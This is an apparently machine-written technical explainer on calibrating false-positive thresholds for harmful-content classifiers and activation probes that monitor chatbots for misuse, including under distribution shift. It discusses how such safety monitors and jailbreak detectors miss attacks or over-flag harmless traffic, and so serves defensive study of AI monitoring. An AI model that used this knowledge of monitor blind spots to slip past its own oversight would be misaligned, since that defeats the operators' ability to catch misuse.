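# Neyman-Pearson Thresholds for Harmful-Content Classifiers under Covariate Shift

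## Harm classifiers, thresholds and false-positive budgets

A harm classifier gives each piece of content a score that estimates how likely the content is to break a rule about harm. Social platforms run these classifiers on posts and images, and AI companies run them on users' requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content.

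The Neyman-Pearson approach settles that trade-off by limiting the rate of one kind of error, here flagging harmless content, and catching as much harmful content as possible within that limit. An operator can easily meet the limit on the examples used to choose the threshold. It is harder to know whether the limit still holds on live traffic, because the mix of requests is different and little of it is labelled. Much of the theory deals with one form of this mismatch, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability that a given input is harmful stays the same.

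### From score to flag

Some harm classifiers are language models trained to classify text. Others are activation probes, which are very small models that take as input the internal numerical states the chatbot already computes as it processes text, so they add almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe reduces a whole prompt to one score, and if the score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues.

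Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, score every token (a word or piece of a word) so that the system can stop a long session midway. Error rates depend on the unit being scored. A classifier that wrongly flags one token in a million would, if its errors were independent, wrongly flag about one in ten harmless sessions of 100,000 tokens. The rates below are per exchange, meaning one request and its reply.

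Providers handle flagged requests differently. On Claude Fable 5.2, classifiers check every request, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A less capable model answers most blocked requests, but attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material that the model reads, so a user can trigger a block with text that someone else wrote. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a further automated check, after which the answer arrives late or not at all. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds a heavier penalty for programmers who use its models directly. A customer can temporarily lose access after enough suspicious activity, but if the customer identifies its end users separately, OpenAI may block only the user concerned,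 after human review and warnings.

A flag may also just trigger a check by a better classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) screen exchanges with a probe that uses little compute, and send only those it flags to a classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage takes some extra computing time, but the user doesn't notice it.

### Five rates and the identity that links them

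If an operator handles one million exchanges a day and the prevalence of harmful ones, written π, is 0.1%, it receives 1,000 harmful exchanges and 999,000 harmless ones each day. Real prevalences can be lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that the estimates might change materially as the company's methods matured. Those categories cover distress rather than misuse, but the measurement problem is the same.

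The false-positive rate, which statisticians call the type I error, is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A false-positive budget, written α, is the highest false-positive rate an operator will accept. The operator in the example has a budget of 0.05%, which allows about 500 wrongly flagged exchanges a day.

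Here are three thresholds for one imaginary classifier, with detection rates invented for the illustration.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | Flag rate | Precision | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01% | 60% | 100 | 400 | 0.07% | 86% | 500 |
| At the budget | 0.05% | 80% | 500 | 200 | 0.13% | 62% | 700 |
| Low | 1% | 95% | 9,990 | 50 | 1.09% | 9% | 10,040 |

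At the threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, ten of every eleven flags land on a harmless exchange. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that are flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct, so precision can be low even when the false-positive rate is low if harmless traffic outnumbers harmful traffic by 999 to 1. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones. Precision also changes with prevalence, even if the classifier stays the same. If prevalence fell to 0.01% and the true-positive and false-positive rates at the budget threshold didn't change, the classifier would produce 80 correct flags and 500 false ones a day, and precision would drop from 62% to 14%.

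Since every flagged item is either harmless or harmful, the rates obey a simple identity:

flag rate = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × detection rate

At the budget threshold, the classifier flags 0.999 × 0.05% + 0.001 × 80%, or about 0.13%, of inputs. Precision is the second term divided by this total.

An operator can measure the flag rate, on the left-hand side of the identity, from its logs without labels, but the three quantities on the right are unknown. A flag rate of 0.13% is consistent with the example, in which the operator just meets its budget, but also with a day on which prevalence was 0.02%, the detection rate was still 80%, and the false-positive rate was 0.114%, more than twice the budget. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for live traffic is a flag rate, the share of all queries refused. In the example, that would be 500 exchanges a day, harmful and harmless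 combined, whereas a false-positive budget of 0.05% allows 500 harmless ones alone.

### Why operators fix a budget

Choosing the threshold with the fewest total errors instead would favor the high threshold in the table, which makes 500 errors a day but misses 400 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. A classifier that flags nothing would make 1,000 errors and be 99.9% accurate. That is a tenth as many errors as the low threshold makes, even though the low threshold catches nearly all the harm.

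The rule that minimises total errors flags an item only if it is more likely harmful than harmless. Let π be the share of items that are harmful, f₁(s) how common a score s is among harmful items, and f₀(s) how common it is among harmless ones. The rule flags an item when π f₁(s) > (1 − π) f₀(s), so if π is 0.1%, its score must be more than 999 times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. This rule gives equal weight to a false flag that wastes a minute of a user's time and a miss that lets through a working recipe for a weapon. If the operator counts a miss as k times as bad as a false flag, the required ratio falls from 999 to 999/k.

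Kramár and colleagues take this route, choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates. They weight the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, partly because attacks are so rare. At the prevalence in the example, one missed attack still counts as much as about 100 false flags, because the weights apply to rates and one percentage point of harmless traffic contains many more exchanges than one percentage point of harmful traffic.

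Weights require someone to choose k, and for rare catastrophes nobody has a defensible value. They also do not fix how many harmless users will be blocked. Across the probes that Kramár and colleagues thresholded in this way, the false-positive rate on short ordinary test prompts ranged from 0.1% to almost 1.9%, in part because those prompts differed from the ones used to choose the thresholds. A false-positive budget sets this rate directly, in terms a product manager can debate, and does not depend on prevalence, which the operator hardly knows. To apply it, the operator needs scores only for harmless examples.

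Sharma and colleagues (2025) set such a budget in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) while staying within limits on false positives. The false-positive rate could be at most half a percentage point above that of an unguarded system on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5% on single-turn ones. They also limited false positives on a set of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. Their earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, had refused about 44% of live traffic, and they called such refusal rates impractical.

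Research papers commonly use looser budgets than the example's. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) test jailbreak detectors at false-positive rates of 5% and 1%, and treat 1% as closer to deployment. At a million exchanges a day, a 5% rate would flag about 50,000 harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues also allow 5%, but on harmless sessions chosen to be difficult, where a classifier should err more often than on everyday traffic.

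The right false-positive budget depends on the harm and on what happens when a request is flagged. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign, a "safety margin" that makes it more confident of catching the dangerous ones (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It went further in biology, launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and blocked users still got an answer from a weaker model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). An August 2026 update cut fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

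An operator may prefer to fix the detection rate and accept whatever false-positive rate results, instead of capping false positives, when a miss is bad enough. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the first stage of one of their systems, choosing a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks. They could do so because a second classifier followed the first. A cap on false positives is the more natural constraint for the threshold that decides whether a user gets an answer, and checking that cap requires labels.

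### Why live traffic has few labels

Labeling an exchange means deciding whether it is harmful under the operator's policy. At one minute each, labeling a million exchanges a day would take about 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Human reviewers therefore mostly see exchanges that automated systems have already flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, for example, describes trained reviewers working alongside the detection system on rare and serious cases. From labels gathered this way, the operator can learn about flagged traffic but very little about the harm that went unflagged.

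Privacy protections further reduce the text that an operator's staff can review. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep them. For organisations that cannot accept this retention, Anthropic's *Covered Models* announces an arrangement in which automated monitoring continues but the customer can hold the retained data in cloud storage it controls. Software can still score this traffic, but the operator's staff may have no text to read afterwards.

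Judging the prompts is difficult too. Cybersecurity specialists labelled the attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues used, and specialists' time is scarce. Specialists also disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time when they rated whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable. They were rating replies rather than requests, but if labels on requests were anywhere near as noisy, a rate of 0.05% would be too small to distinguish from labelling disagreement.

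Some labelling disagreements are about the policy, and more expertise will not settle them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, falls under high-risk dual use. Whether a request is legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and with what permission, and a labeller often cannot tell either from the text. The measured false-positive rate therefore depends on how reviewers label these ambiguous cases. If they decided that 250 of the day's 500 false flags were harmful after all, the rate would halve even though the classifier had not changed.

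Operators and researchers respond by making labelled data instead of collecting it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* post (2025) describes the method. Staff write a list of allowed and forbidden content (recipes for mustard are fine, recipes for mustard gas are not), a language model generates many prompts and replies of both kinds, and a contractor supplies extra harmless queries. Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million passages from automated attacks and vendors, labelled by a language model. The model works through a fixed set of policy questions and leaves a passage unlabelled unless every reachable answer agrees. This keeps bad labels out, but it probably also removes many of the borderline harmless requests on which a classifier is most likely to raise a false alarm.

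Collections of real conversations are closer to live traffic, but researchers filter them too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets every threshold on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, after dropping duplicates, conversations marked toxic and anything longer than 512 tokens. A live system also gets long messages and follow-up questions. The share of harmful prompts can differ from live traffic even more. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) reports 4,698 benign and 384 toxic prompts in the training portion of ToxicChat, a standard labelled set of user prompts. This prevalence of 7.6% is about 76 times the figure in the example.

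### Source, target and the evidence at hand

The operator sets the threshold on labelled data, called the source, and applies it to live traffic, called the target. The calibration set is the part of the source held back from training and used only to choose the threshold. The operator can choose a threshold at which the classifier flags no more than 0.05% of the harmless calibration examples. The operator wants to know whether the classifier will also flag no more than 0.05% of the 999,000 harmless exchanges that arrive on a given day, and how sure it can be without labelling them.

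Labelled source data give an estimate of the classifier's false-positive rate on the source, with precision limited by the size of the calibration set. The same rate applies to the target if harmless items have the same score distribution in both places, but source labels alone are not enough to check whether they do.

An operator that scores a million unlabelled live exchanges a day can measure the flag rate almost exactly and check whether live inputs resemble the calibration set. Without labels, however, it cannot tell which flagged exchanges were harmless, so any conclusion about the false-positive rate depends on an assumption about how the calibration data and live traffic are related, such as covariate shift.

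The only direct evidence about harmless traffic in the target comes from a few live labels, perhaps hundreds or thousands of exchanges that reviewers have read. How useful they are depends heavily on how the operator picks the exchanges. In the example, 1,000 exchanges drawn at random from the day's traffic would contain 0.5 false flags on average, compared with about 380 in 1,000 drawn from the flagged exchanges.

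## Setting the threshold when labelled benign data match the traffic

If the harmless examples in the calibration set come from the same distribution as harmless live traffic, an operator can work out which items an ideal classifier would flag. The operator can also bound the chance that a threshold set on n examples gives a false-positive rate above the allowed limit.

### The best rule when both distributions are known

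The ideal rule comes from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They looked for rules of behaviour which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", rather than trying to learn whether any single hypothesis is true. They compared the two kinds of error to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, and left the balance between them to the investigator. For a harm classifier, the hypothesis under test is that an exchange is harmless, and flagging the exchange means rejecting that hypothesis.

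Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the frequencies of a whole input x, instead of its score as before, among harmful and harmless items. Their ratio, r(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x), is the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, among all tests with a false-positive rate of at most α, the one with the highest detection rate flags x when r(x) is above some cut-off c and passes it when r(x) is below c. The false-positive budget α determines c.

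*The Shadow Price of Power*, a 2009 teaching note, gives an economic reason for using the ratio instead of, say, the difference. Flagging one more input adds f₁(x) to the detection rate and f₀(x) to the false-positive rate, so r(x) measures the detection gained per unit of false-positive budget. A sensible operator therefore flags the inputs with the highest ratios first. In the note's terms, the cut-off c is the price at which the operator stops spending the budget. The imaginary classifier tabulated earlier also has diminishing returns. Moving from its high threshold to the one at the budget catches 200 more harmful exchanges a day and adds 400 false flags. Moving on to the low threshold catches only 150 more and adds about 9,500 false flags.

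Sometimes many inputs share the ratio c exactly, and no cut-off uses up the budget. Say a classifier gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and 0.03% of harmless exchanges score 10 while 0.1% score 9. Flagging only the 10s leaves part of a 0.05% budget unspent, and flagging the 9s as well takes the rate to 0.13%. The lemma's answer is to flag every 10 and a random fifth of the 9s, since 0.03% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.05%. In general, the test flags inputs on the boundary with probability

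γ = (α − P₀(r > c)) / P₀(r = c)

where P₀ is the probability among harmless inputs. Richard Lockhart, in the lecture notes Simon Fraser University's *Hypothesis Testing*, works through a case of this kind and then remarks that nobody uses the procedure. Statisticians pick a budget that some cut-off meets exactly. An operator has a further reason to avoid it, because two users who sent the same request could get different treatment. A finer score largely removes the problem.

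The proof of the lemma is short. Let φ*(x) be the probability with which the lemma's test flags x, and φ(x) the same for any rival test that keeps within the budget. For every input,

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) × (f₁(x) − c f₀(x)) ≥ 0

If r(x) is above c, the second factor is positive, and the first cannot be negative because φ*(x) is 1. If r(x) is below c, the second factor is negative, and the first cannot be positive because φ*(x) is 0. On the boundary the product is zero. Adding up over all inputs gives

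detection rate of φ* − detection rate of φ ≥ c × (α − false-positive rate of φ) ≥ 0

so the rival catches no more harm. The rival can differ from φ* only by exchanging some inputs that φ* flags for others that it passes, and each exchange gives up inputs that buy more than c per unit of budget for inputs that buy less. Neyman and Pearson argued in this way about two overlapping regions of equal size, and lecture notes from Louisiana State University condense the argument into a single integral inequality.

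### Why a probability of harm will do

Nobody can write down f₀ and f₁ for text, but the lemma needs only the order in which the ratio ranks inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(harmful | x) = π r(x) / (π r(x) + 1 − π)

which rises whenever r(x) rises. A classifier that estimates the probability of harm well therefore ranks inputs as the likelihood ratio does, and a threshold on either one can produce the same flags.

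Prevalence changes each input's probability of being harmful but not the ranking of inputs. An input with a ratio of 999 has a 50% probability of being harmful at the example's prevalence of 0.1%, and about 98.8% at the 7.6% found in ToxicChat. An operator who flagged everything above 50% would therefore apply very different standards to the two populations. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two bell curves, with harmless scores centred on 0 and harmful scores on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.65 keeps the false-positive rate at 5% whatever the prevalence. The threshold that minimises total errors is 1 when the classes are equally common, which gives a false-positive rate of 16%. If harmful items become twice as common as harmless ones, that threshold falls to 0.65 and the false-positive rate rises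 to 25.7%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would be about 4.45 and catch only 0.7% of harmful items, while a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would catch about 10%.

The lemma guarantees the most detection only for a score that ranks inputs correctly. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) train detectors on safe prompts alone, so that detecting new kinds of attack does not depend on examples of old ones. One of their detectors measures how far a prompt's internal activations lie from those of similar safe prompts. Its score reflects how rare an input is among harmless traffic and uses no information about f₁. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, an unsafe prompt outscored a safe one 93.7% of the time, against 97.2% for a simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe prompts. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the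 figures were 76.2% for the detector and 98.2% for the classifier. An operator can set a threshold on either score to meet a false-positive budget, but the score that ranks inputs less accurately will catch less harmful content at that budget.

### From known distributions to a calibration set

If the threshold is lowered until the classifier flags a share α of the harmless calibration examples, the true false-positive rate will often exceed α. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on the same two bell curves with a budget of 5%. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, about half of them harmless, and set a threshold on each. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-positive rate within 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. Because the threshold is estimated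 from a sample, it is too low about as often as it is too high, and a threshold that is too low exceeds the budget.

Their remedy is to leave a margin of exactly the size that chance requires. The operator sorts the n harmless calibration scores from lowest to highest, takes the k-th as the threshold, and flags whatever scores above it. To find k, let t be the score that a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below t, which means that at least k of the n calibration scores lie below t. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the count follows a binomial distribution and

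chance of breaking the budget ≤ Σ (j from k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The two sides are equal if the scores are continuous, and ties can only make the chance smaller. The operator then picks the smallest k for which the sum is at most δ, because a lower threshold catches more harm. On the simulated data sets, thresholds chosen with δ = 5% kept the budget at least 95% of the time.

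This calculation does not depend on the classifier's quality or the distribution of its scores. A bad classifier gets the same protection against false positives but misses more harmful content. The calibration examples must stay out of training, though, because a classifier tends to give artificially low scores to harmless examples it has learned from.

The failure probability δ refers to the draw of the calibration set. If many operators each drew their own set and used δ = 5%, on average at most one in twenty would get a threshold whose true false-positive rate exceeded the budget, and their rates would stay above it until they next recalibrated. δ does not cover daily variation in the number of false flags. Even at a true rate of exactly 0.05%, the number in the example would vary around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22.

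### How many harmless examples it takes

The most cautious choice is k = n, which makes the highest harmless score the threshold. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^n, the chance that all n scores fall below t. If even this exceeds δ, no threshold taken from the calibration scores will do. The smallest usable sample therefore satisfies

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-positive budget | Harmless examples needed at δ = 5% |
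|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

For small budgets, the minimum sample size is about 3/α, so halving the budget doubles the sample. Lowering δ has a smaller effect. At a budget of 0.05%, reducing the failure probability δ from 5% to 1% raises the minimum from 5,990 examples to 9,209. At a minute per label, labelling 5,990 examples takes about 100 hours.

The minimum sample size can be a serious obstacle in medicine, where the class that needs protection is often rare. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, cite a lung-cancer data set with only 31 patients of the relevant type, when the order-statistic rule needs 59 at a budget of 5%. They remove the minimum by assuming that the data in each class follow a normal distribution, and compute a cautious threshold from the estimated mean and spread. On a breast-cancer data set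 too small for the order-statistic rule at budgets up to 8%, this method exceeded the budget in at most 2.9% of random splits, when 10% was allowed. The threshold would depend far more on the normality assumption at a budget of 0.05%, where a normal curve puts it about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean and a small sample has almost no scores to check the curve against. Tong, Xia and colleagues recommend the order-statistic rule when the sample is large enough and the score depends on more than a few features. An AI company has plenty of harmless exchanges, so it has little reason to assume a normal distribution.

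An operator with exactly 5,990 harmless calibration examples can meet the guarantee by setting the threshold at their highest score. A new harmless item is equally likely to take any of the 5,991 places in the combined ranking, so on average it scores above the threshold once in 5,991 times. The average false-positive rate is therefore 0.017%, a third of what the operator allowed. With more data, the operator can set the threshold below a few of the harmless calibration scores, which brings the average false-positive rate closer to the limit.

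| Harmless calibration examples | Number that may score above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | False flags a day in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,990 | 0 | 0.017% | 167 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 0.025% | 250 |
| 100,000 | 38 | 0.039% | 390 |
| 1,000,000 | about 460 | 0.046% | about 460 |

Leaving part of the budget unused means missing more harm. With 5,990 examples, half of all calibration sets would give a true rate below about 0.012%. That is close to the rate at the high threshold in the earlier table, which misses 200 more harmful exchanges a day than the threshold at the budget. The smallest sample is also sensitive to labelling errors. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmful exchange as harmless, its score may well be the highest in the set and become the threshold, and the classifier would then flag almost nothing. With 100,000 examples, one such mistake hardly moves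 the threshold.

Tong, Feng and Li developed the rule partly because earlier guarantees required more data than most users have, or were too conservative. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a standard general-purpose bound, shows the size of the difference. It limits the gap between the true and the observed share of scores above a threshold, at every threshold at once. The gap exceeds ε somewhere with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = log(40)/(2ε²), or about 1.8 million examples for a margin of 0.1 percentage points, which is twice the whole budget in the example. The operator would need a margin of 0.05 points, and so about 7.4 million examples, to certify even a threshold that no calibration example exceeds, compared with 5,990 under the rule.

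The inequality needs so many examples because its margin is the same at every false-positive rate, although an observed rate near 0.05% varies much less from sample to sample than one near 50%. With 1.8 million examples, the standard error of an observed rate of 0.05% is about 0.0017 percentage points, a sixtieth of the margin. The uniform margin lets the operator choose any threshold after seeing the whole curve of false-positive rates, whereas the order-statistic rule covers only the k fixed in advance by n, α and δ. An operator who tries ten classifiers on one calibration set and keeps the one with the most convenient threshold weakens the guarantee, unless the calculation allows for the ten attempts.

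### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one threshold

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank new cases against held-out ones, offers a similar rule with a weaker promise. The conformal p-value of a new item with score s is

p = (1 + number of harmless calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few harmless examples look as suspicious as the new item. If the new item is harmless and comes from the same distribution as those examples, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that p is at most α is at most α. An operator who flags every item with p ≤ α therefore has a false-positive rate within the budget on average.

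The average is over both calibration sets and new items. At a budget of 0.05%, the rule can start flagging with only 1,999 harmless examples, because 1/(1,999 + 1) is 0.05%. It then flags any item that scores above the highest calibration score, as the order-statistic rule does with 5,990 examples. But with only 1,999, the true false-positive rate exceeds the budget for 37% of calibration sets. The average stays within the budget because other sets give rates well below 0.05%.

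Even with 100,000 examples, the true rate under the conformal threshold still exceeds the budget about 48% of the time, though by less, since it now stays close to 0.05%. The conformal rule allows 49 of the examples to score above the threshold, while the order-statistic rule with δ = 5% allows 38.

An operator who recalibrates every week on fresh data might accept the average guarantee, because good and bad weeks balance out in the long run. If an operator instead keeps one threshold for a year, all 365 million decisions depend on the same calibration set, and if that set happens to put the threshold too low, the error lasts all year. The guarantee with probability 1 − δ suits that operator better, although its higher threshold misses more harmful content.

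### Leaving some items undecided

Capping the false-positive rate does not limit the miss rate. For the example's classifier, a threshold that cuts misses to 5% raises the false-positive rate to 1%, so no threshold can keep misses to 5% and false positives to 0.05%.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, avoid this by letting the classifier leave some items undecided. It treats items above an upper threshold as harmful and items below a lower one as harmless, and leaves the rest for further assessment. A platform could send those to a reviewer or, as in the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, to a classifier that uses more compute.

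The limits then apply to what Rava and Gang call selective error rates, which count only items that receive a decision. The selective false-positive rate is the share of those harmless items that are flagged, and the selective miss rate is the share of those harmful items that are passed. If the example's operator used the budget threshold as the upper one and the low threshold as the lower one, about 9,640 exchanges a day would fall between them, 150 of them harmful. Of the 850 harmful exchanges the classifier decided, it would pass 50, a selective miss rate of 5.9%. The selective false-positive rate would be a little above 0.05%, because the same 500 false flags are divided by fewer harmless exchanges. Keeping the selective false-positive rate within α also keeps the ordinary rate within α, provided that undecided items do not count as flags.

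When two thresholds are chosen from data, the calibration set offers so many possible pairs that a bad one may pass a test by luck. The usual correction requires stronger evidence for each pair as the number of pairs grows. Rava and Gang instead tie all the pairs to one random process for each class, a martingale, whose expected next value always equals its present value. A bad pair can pass only if this process crosses a critical level, and they calculate the exact probability of a crossing. They then merge the passing pairs into a rule that decides at least as many cases as any single pair. Both error limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

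In simulations where each class followed a bell curve, with a 10% limit on each of the two error rates and 500 calibration examples per class, the method broke a limit in at most 0.5% of 5,000 repetitions, well below the allowed 5%. A baseline that matched the observed error rates to the limits broke one in 49.5% to 77.3% of repetitions. In exchange, the method left more cases undecided when the classes overlapped heavily. With the curves two standard deviations apart, it left 42.2% undecided, compared with 19.4% for a rule based on the true distributions. At three standard deviations, the method left only 1.7% undecided. On a harder problem with ring-shaped classes and 100 calibration examples per class, it left 20.1% undecided at one setting, while two versions of an earlier method, Learn then Test, left 77.6% and 99.9%.

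These limits are 200 times looser than the example's budget. Capping misses also requires labelled harmful examples that resemble future attacks, which are much harder to collect than harmless examples.

### The shared distribution

The binomial calculation works because a share α of harmless live items exceeds t, and each harmless calibration item exceeds t with the same probability. Tong, Feng and Li acknowledge that their rule is limited by its need for independent draws from one distribution within each class. Independence can fail even when the traffic has not changed. If 6,000 calibration prompts come from 300 customers who each send near-copies of the same request, they carry much less information than 6,000 unrelated prompts, and the calculated δ is too optimistic.

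The calibration set must have the same mix of harmless items as the traffic, but prevalence need not match, because only harmless scores enter the calculation. Suppose security professionals start using the system, and their legitimate requests, which the calibration set lacks, become 2% of harmless traffic. If the classifier flags 5% of those requests and 0.05% of the rest, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.15%, three times the budget, or nearly 1,500 false flags a day. A larger calibration set drawn from the old mix would only estimate the wrong threshold more precisely. Weighted versions of the rule and Neyman-Pearson transfer learning are designed to correct for such differences, using extra assumptions or extra labels.

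## Which changes in traffic move the false-positive rate

For a fixed classifier and threshold t, the false-positive rate depends only on harmless traffic:

false-positive rate = Σ f₀(x), summed over all inputs x with s(x) > t

The sum doesn't include prevalence or f₁, the distribution of harmful inputs, so a change in traffic can push the false-positive rate above its limit only if it changes the mix of harmless inputs.

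The scores also have to stay fixed, and an update to the chatbot can change an activation probe's scores on identical traffic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if such an update at least doubles or at least halves its false positives. Other detectors score a prompt by comparing it with a stored set of examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing those examples can substantially alter which attacks the detector catches.

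### Changes in the harmful traffic

Suppose a wave of familiar attacks raises prevalence in the example from 0.1% to 1%. At the budget threshold, the classifier still flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, which is now about 495 a day because only 990,000 are harmless. It catches 8,000 harmful ones, so precision rises from 62% to 94%. If prevalence instead stays at 0.1% and attackers find a jailbreak that halves the detection rate to 40%, false flags stay at about 500 a day and precision falls from 62% to 44%. The classifier then misses 600 harmful exchanges a day instead of 200, but the operator is still within its false-positive budget.

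*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work on transferring a Neyman-Pearson classifier between data sets let only the harmful class change. In that case, an operator can pool harmless examples from both data sets. If the harmless distributions differ, a classifier that meets the false-positive limit on the source data set may exceed it on the target.

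Censorship can change class proportions in the same way as a wave of attacks. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* uses posts about strikes from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform where censors had removed an unknown share of the reports of real strikes. The paper treats missing a real report as the error to limit. Five standard classifiers missed between 67% and 100% of real reports, while Neyman-Pearson versions with a 20% limit missed 15% to 20%. All the posts came from the censored platform, so the experiment does not show how the classifiers would do on uncensored posts. Applying the results to those posts requires assuming that censors delete reports at random, because a censor who removes the most explicit ones first would change the distribution within the class.

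When prevalence changes, the inputs within each class may change too. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that error rates may not hold when class proportions change, if the inputs cause the class or if the class contains subclasses that grow at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that in many domains the class causes the inputs. An epidemic increases the number of infected patients but does not change their symptoms, so a test's error rates carry over. The same should be true of a classifier during a wave of familiar attacks, which adds harmful inputs like those seen before.

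Attackers can still affect the false-positive rate indirectly. If a jailbreak template becomes popular and ordinary users wrap it around harmless requests, those requests count as harmless traffic but probably score high.

### Four kinds of shift

Let p(x) be how common an input x is in the source and q(x) how common it is in the target. The subscripts 0 and 1 again mark harmless and harmful items, so p₀ and q₀ are the distributions of harmless items in the source and target. Let η(x) be the probability that input x is harmful.

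| Shift | Formal condition | Example in moderation | False-positive rate at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | q₀ = p₀ and q₁ = p₁, but π changes | More attacks of the usual kinds | Unchanged |
| Covariate shift | η stays the same, but q(x) ≠ p(x) | Universities adopt the chatbot and biology questions become more common | Can rise or fall |
| Concept shift | q(x) = p(x), but η changes | A new policy permits requests that the old one banned | Can rise or fall |
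| Posterior drift | q(x) = p(x), and η_source = φ(η_target) for a strictly increasing φ | The contractor who labelled the source is stricter than the policy team | Can rise or fall |

Shimodaira introduced covariate shift in 2000, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). Label shift is also called target shift or prior probability shift. Scott (2018) introduced posterior drift in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* as a model of how annotators err. It is a mild form of concept shift in which the probabilities change but keep their order.

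Concept shift can push the false-positive rate over budget even when the requests and their scores stay the same. If a new policy permits 200 of the 800 harmful exchanges that the example's classifier catches each day, false flags rise from 500 to 700, and the rate from 0.05% to 0.07%. With posterior drift, the problem arises during calibration, because the strict contractor marks borderline requests as harmful and so removes them from the harmless calibration set. This makes the threshold too low, and the classifier flags too many exchanges that the policy team considers harmless.

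Real traffic often changes in several of these ways at once. Scott therefore defines a broader class, covariate shift with posterior drift, in which the input mix may change freely as long as the order of inputs ranked by η stays the same. Label shift belongs to this class because a change in prevalence multiplies every input's odds of being harmful by the same factor, which preserves their order.

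### How covariate shift changes the harmless traffic

Under covariate shift, no single input becomes more or less likely to be harmful. The harmless distribution changes anyway, because by Bayes' rule it depends on the mix of inputs:

p₀(x) = p(x) (1 − η(x)) / (1 − π_source)

q₀(x) = q(x) (1 − η(x)) / (1 − π_target)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels η(x). With the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), this gives

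q₀(x) = w(x) p₀(x) (1 − π_source) / (1 − π_target)

The last fraction is the same for every input. It is about 0.925 when prevalence is 7.6% in the source, as in ToxicChat, and 0.1% in the target, and it is close to 1 when harm is rare in both. Summing the formula over the flagged inputs gives the new false-positive rate:

target rate = source rate × (average weight of flagged harmless source items) / (average weight of all harmless source items)

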